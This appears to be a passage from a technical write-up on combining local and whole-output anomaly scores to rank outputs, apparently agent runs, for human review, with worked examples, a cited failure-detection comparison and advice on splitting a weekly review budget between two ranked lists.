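A score for the whole output can detect problems spread throughout it, and the highest unit score can detect a local error. The simplest way to use both is to standardise each on trusted outputs and add them, but this can dilute a local error again. Suppose output A has a local score of 3.1 standard deviations and a whole-output score of 0, while output B scores 1.6 on both. The sums are 3.1 and 3.2, so B ranks higher even though A contains the more unusual unit.

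Ranking by the lower of the two p-values avoids this. For normally distributed scores, A's lower p-value is about 0.001 and B's is about 0.055, so A ranks first. Doubling the lower p-value corrects for having two chances to get a low one.

A reviewer can also keep two ranked lists and read from the top of each, skipping duplicates. Naagarajan and Streif compared the highest step distance with the text embedding of the whole run, each at a 10% false positive rate. Of 144 failures, both scores flagged 62, the step distance alone flagged 18, the embedding alone flagged 28, and neither flagged 36. Together they caught 75% of the failures, compared with 56% for the step distance and 63% for the embedding when used separately.

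The two lists together could flag up to 20% of good runs, so they should be compared with a single combined score at that rate. The sum of three scores caught 71%. The difference is small, and 44 of the 46 disagreements came from retail runs, which had only five successes as a reference. Separate lists therefore do about as well as adding the scores here, and they make it easier to see which score is finding errors.

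Without labels, it is reasonable to start by splitting reviews equally between the local list and the whole-output list. A team with 200 reviews a week could read 90 outputs from each list and 20 chosen at random. Later, it should move reviews to the list with more errors near its cutoff, even if the other list has more errors in total. Suppose reviewers found 14 errors in the local list, two of them in the last 30 reviews, and nine in the whole-output list, four of them in the last 30. The next reviews should go to the whole-output list.
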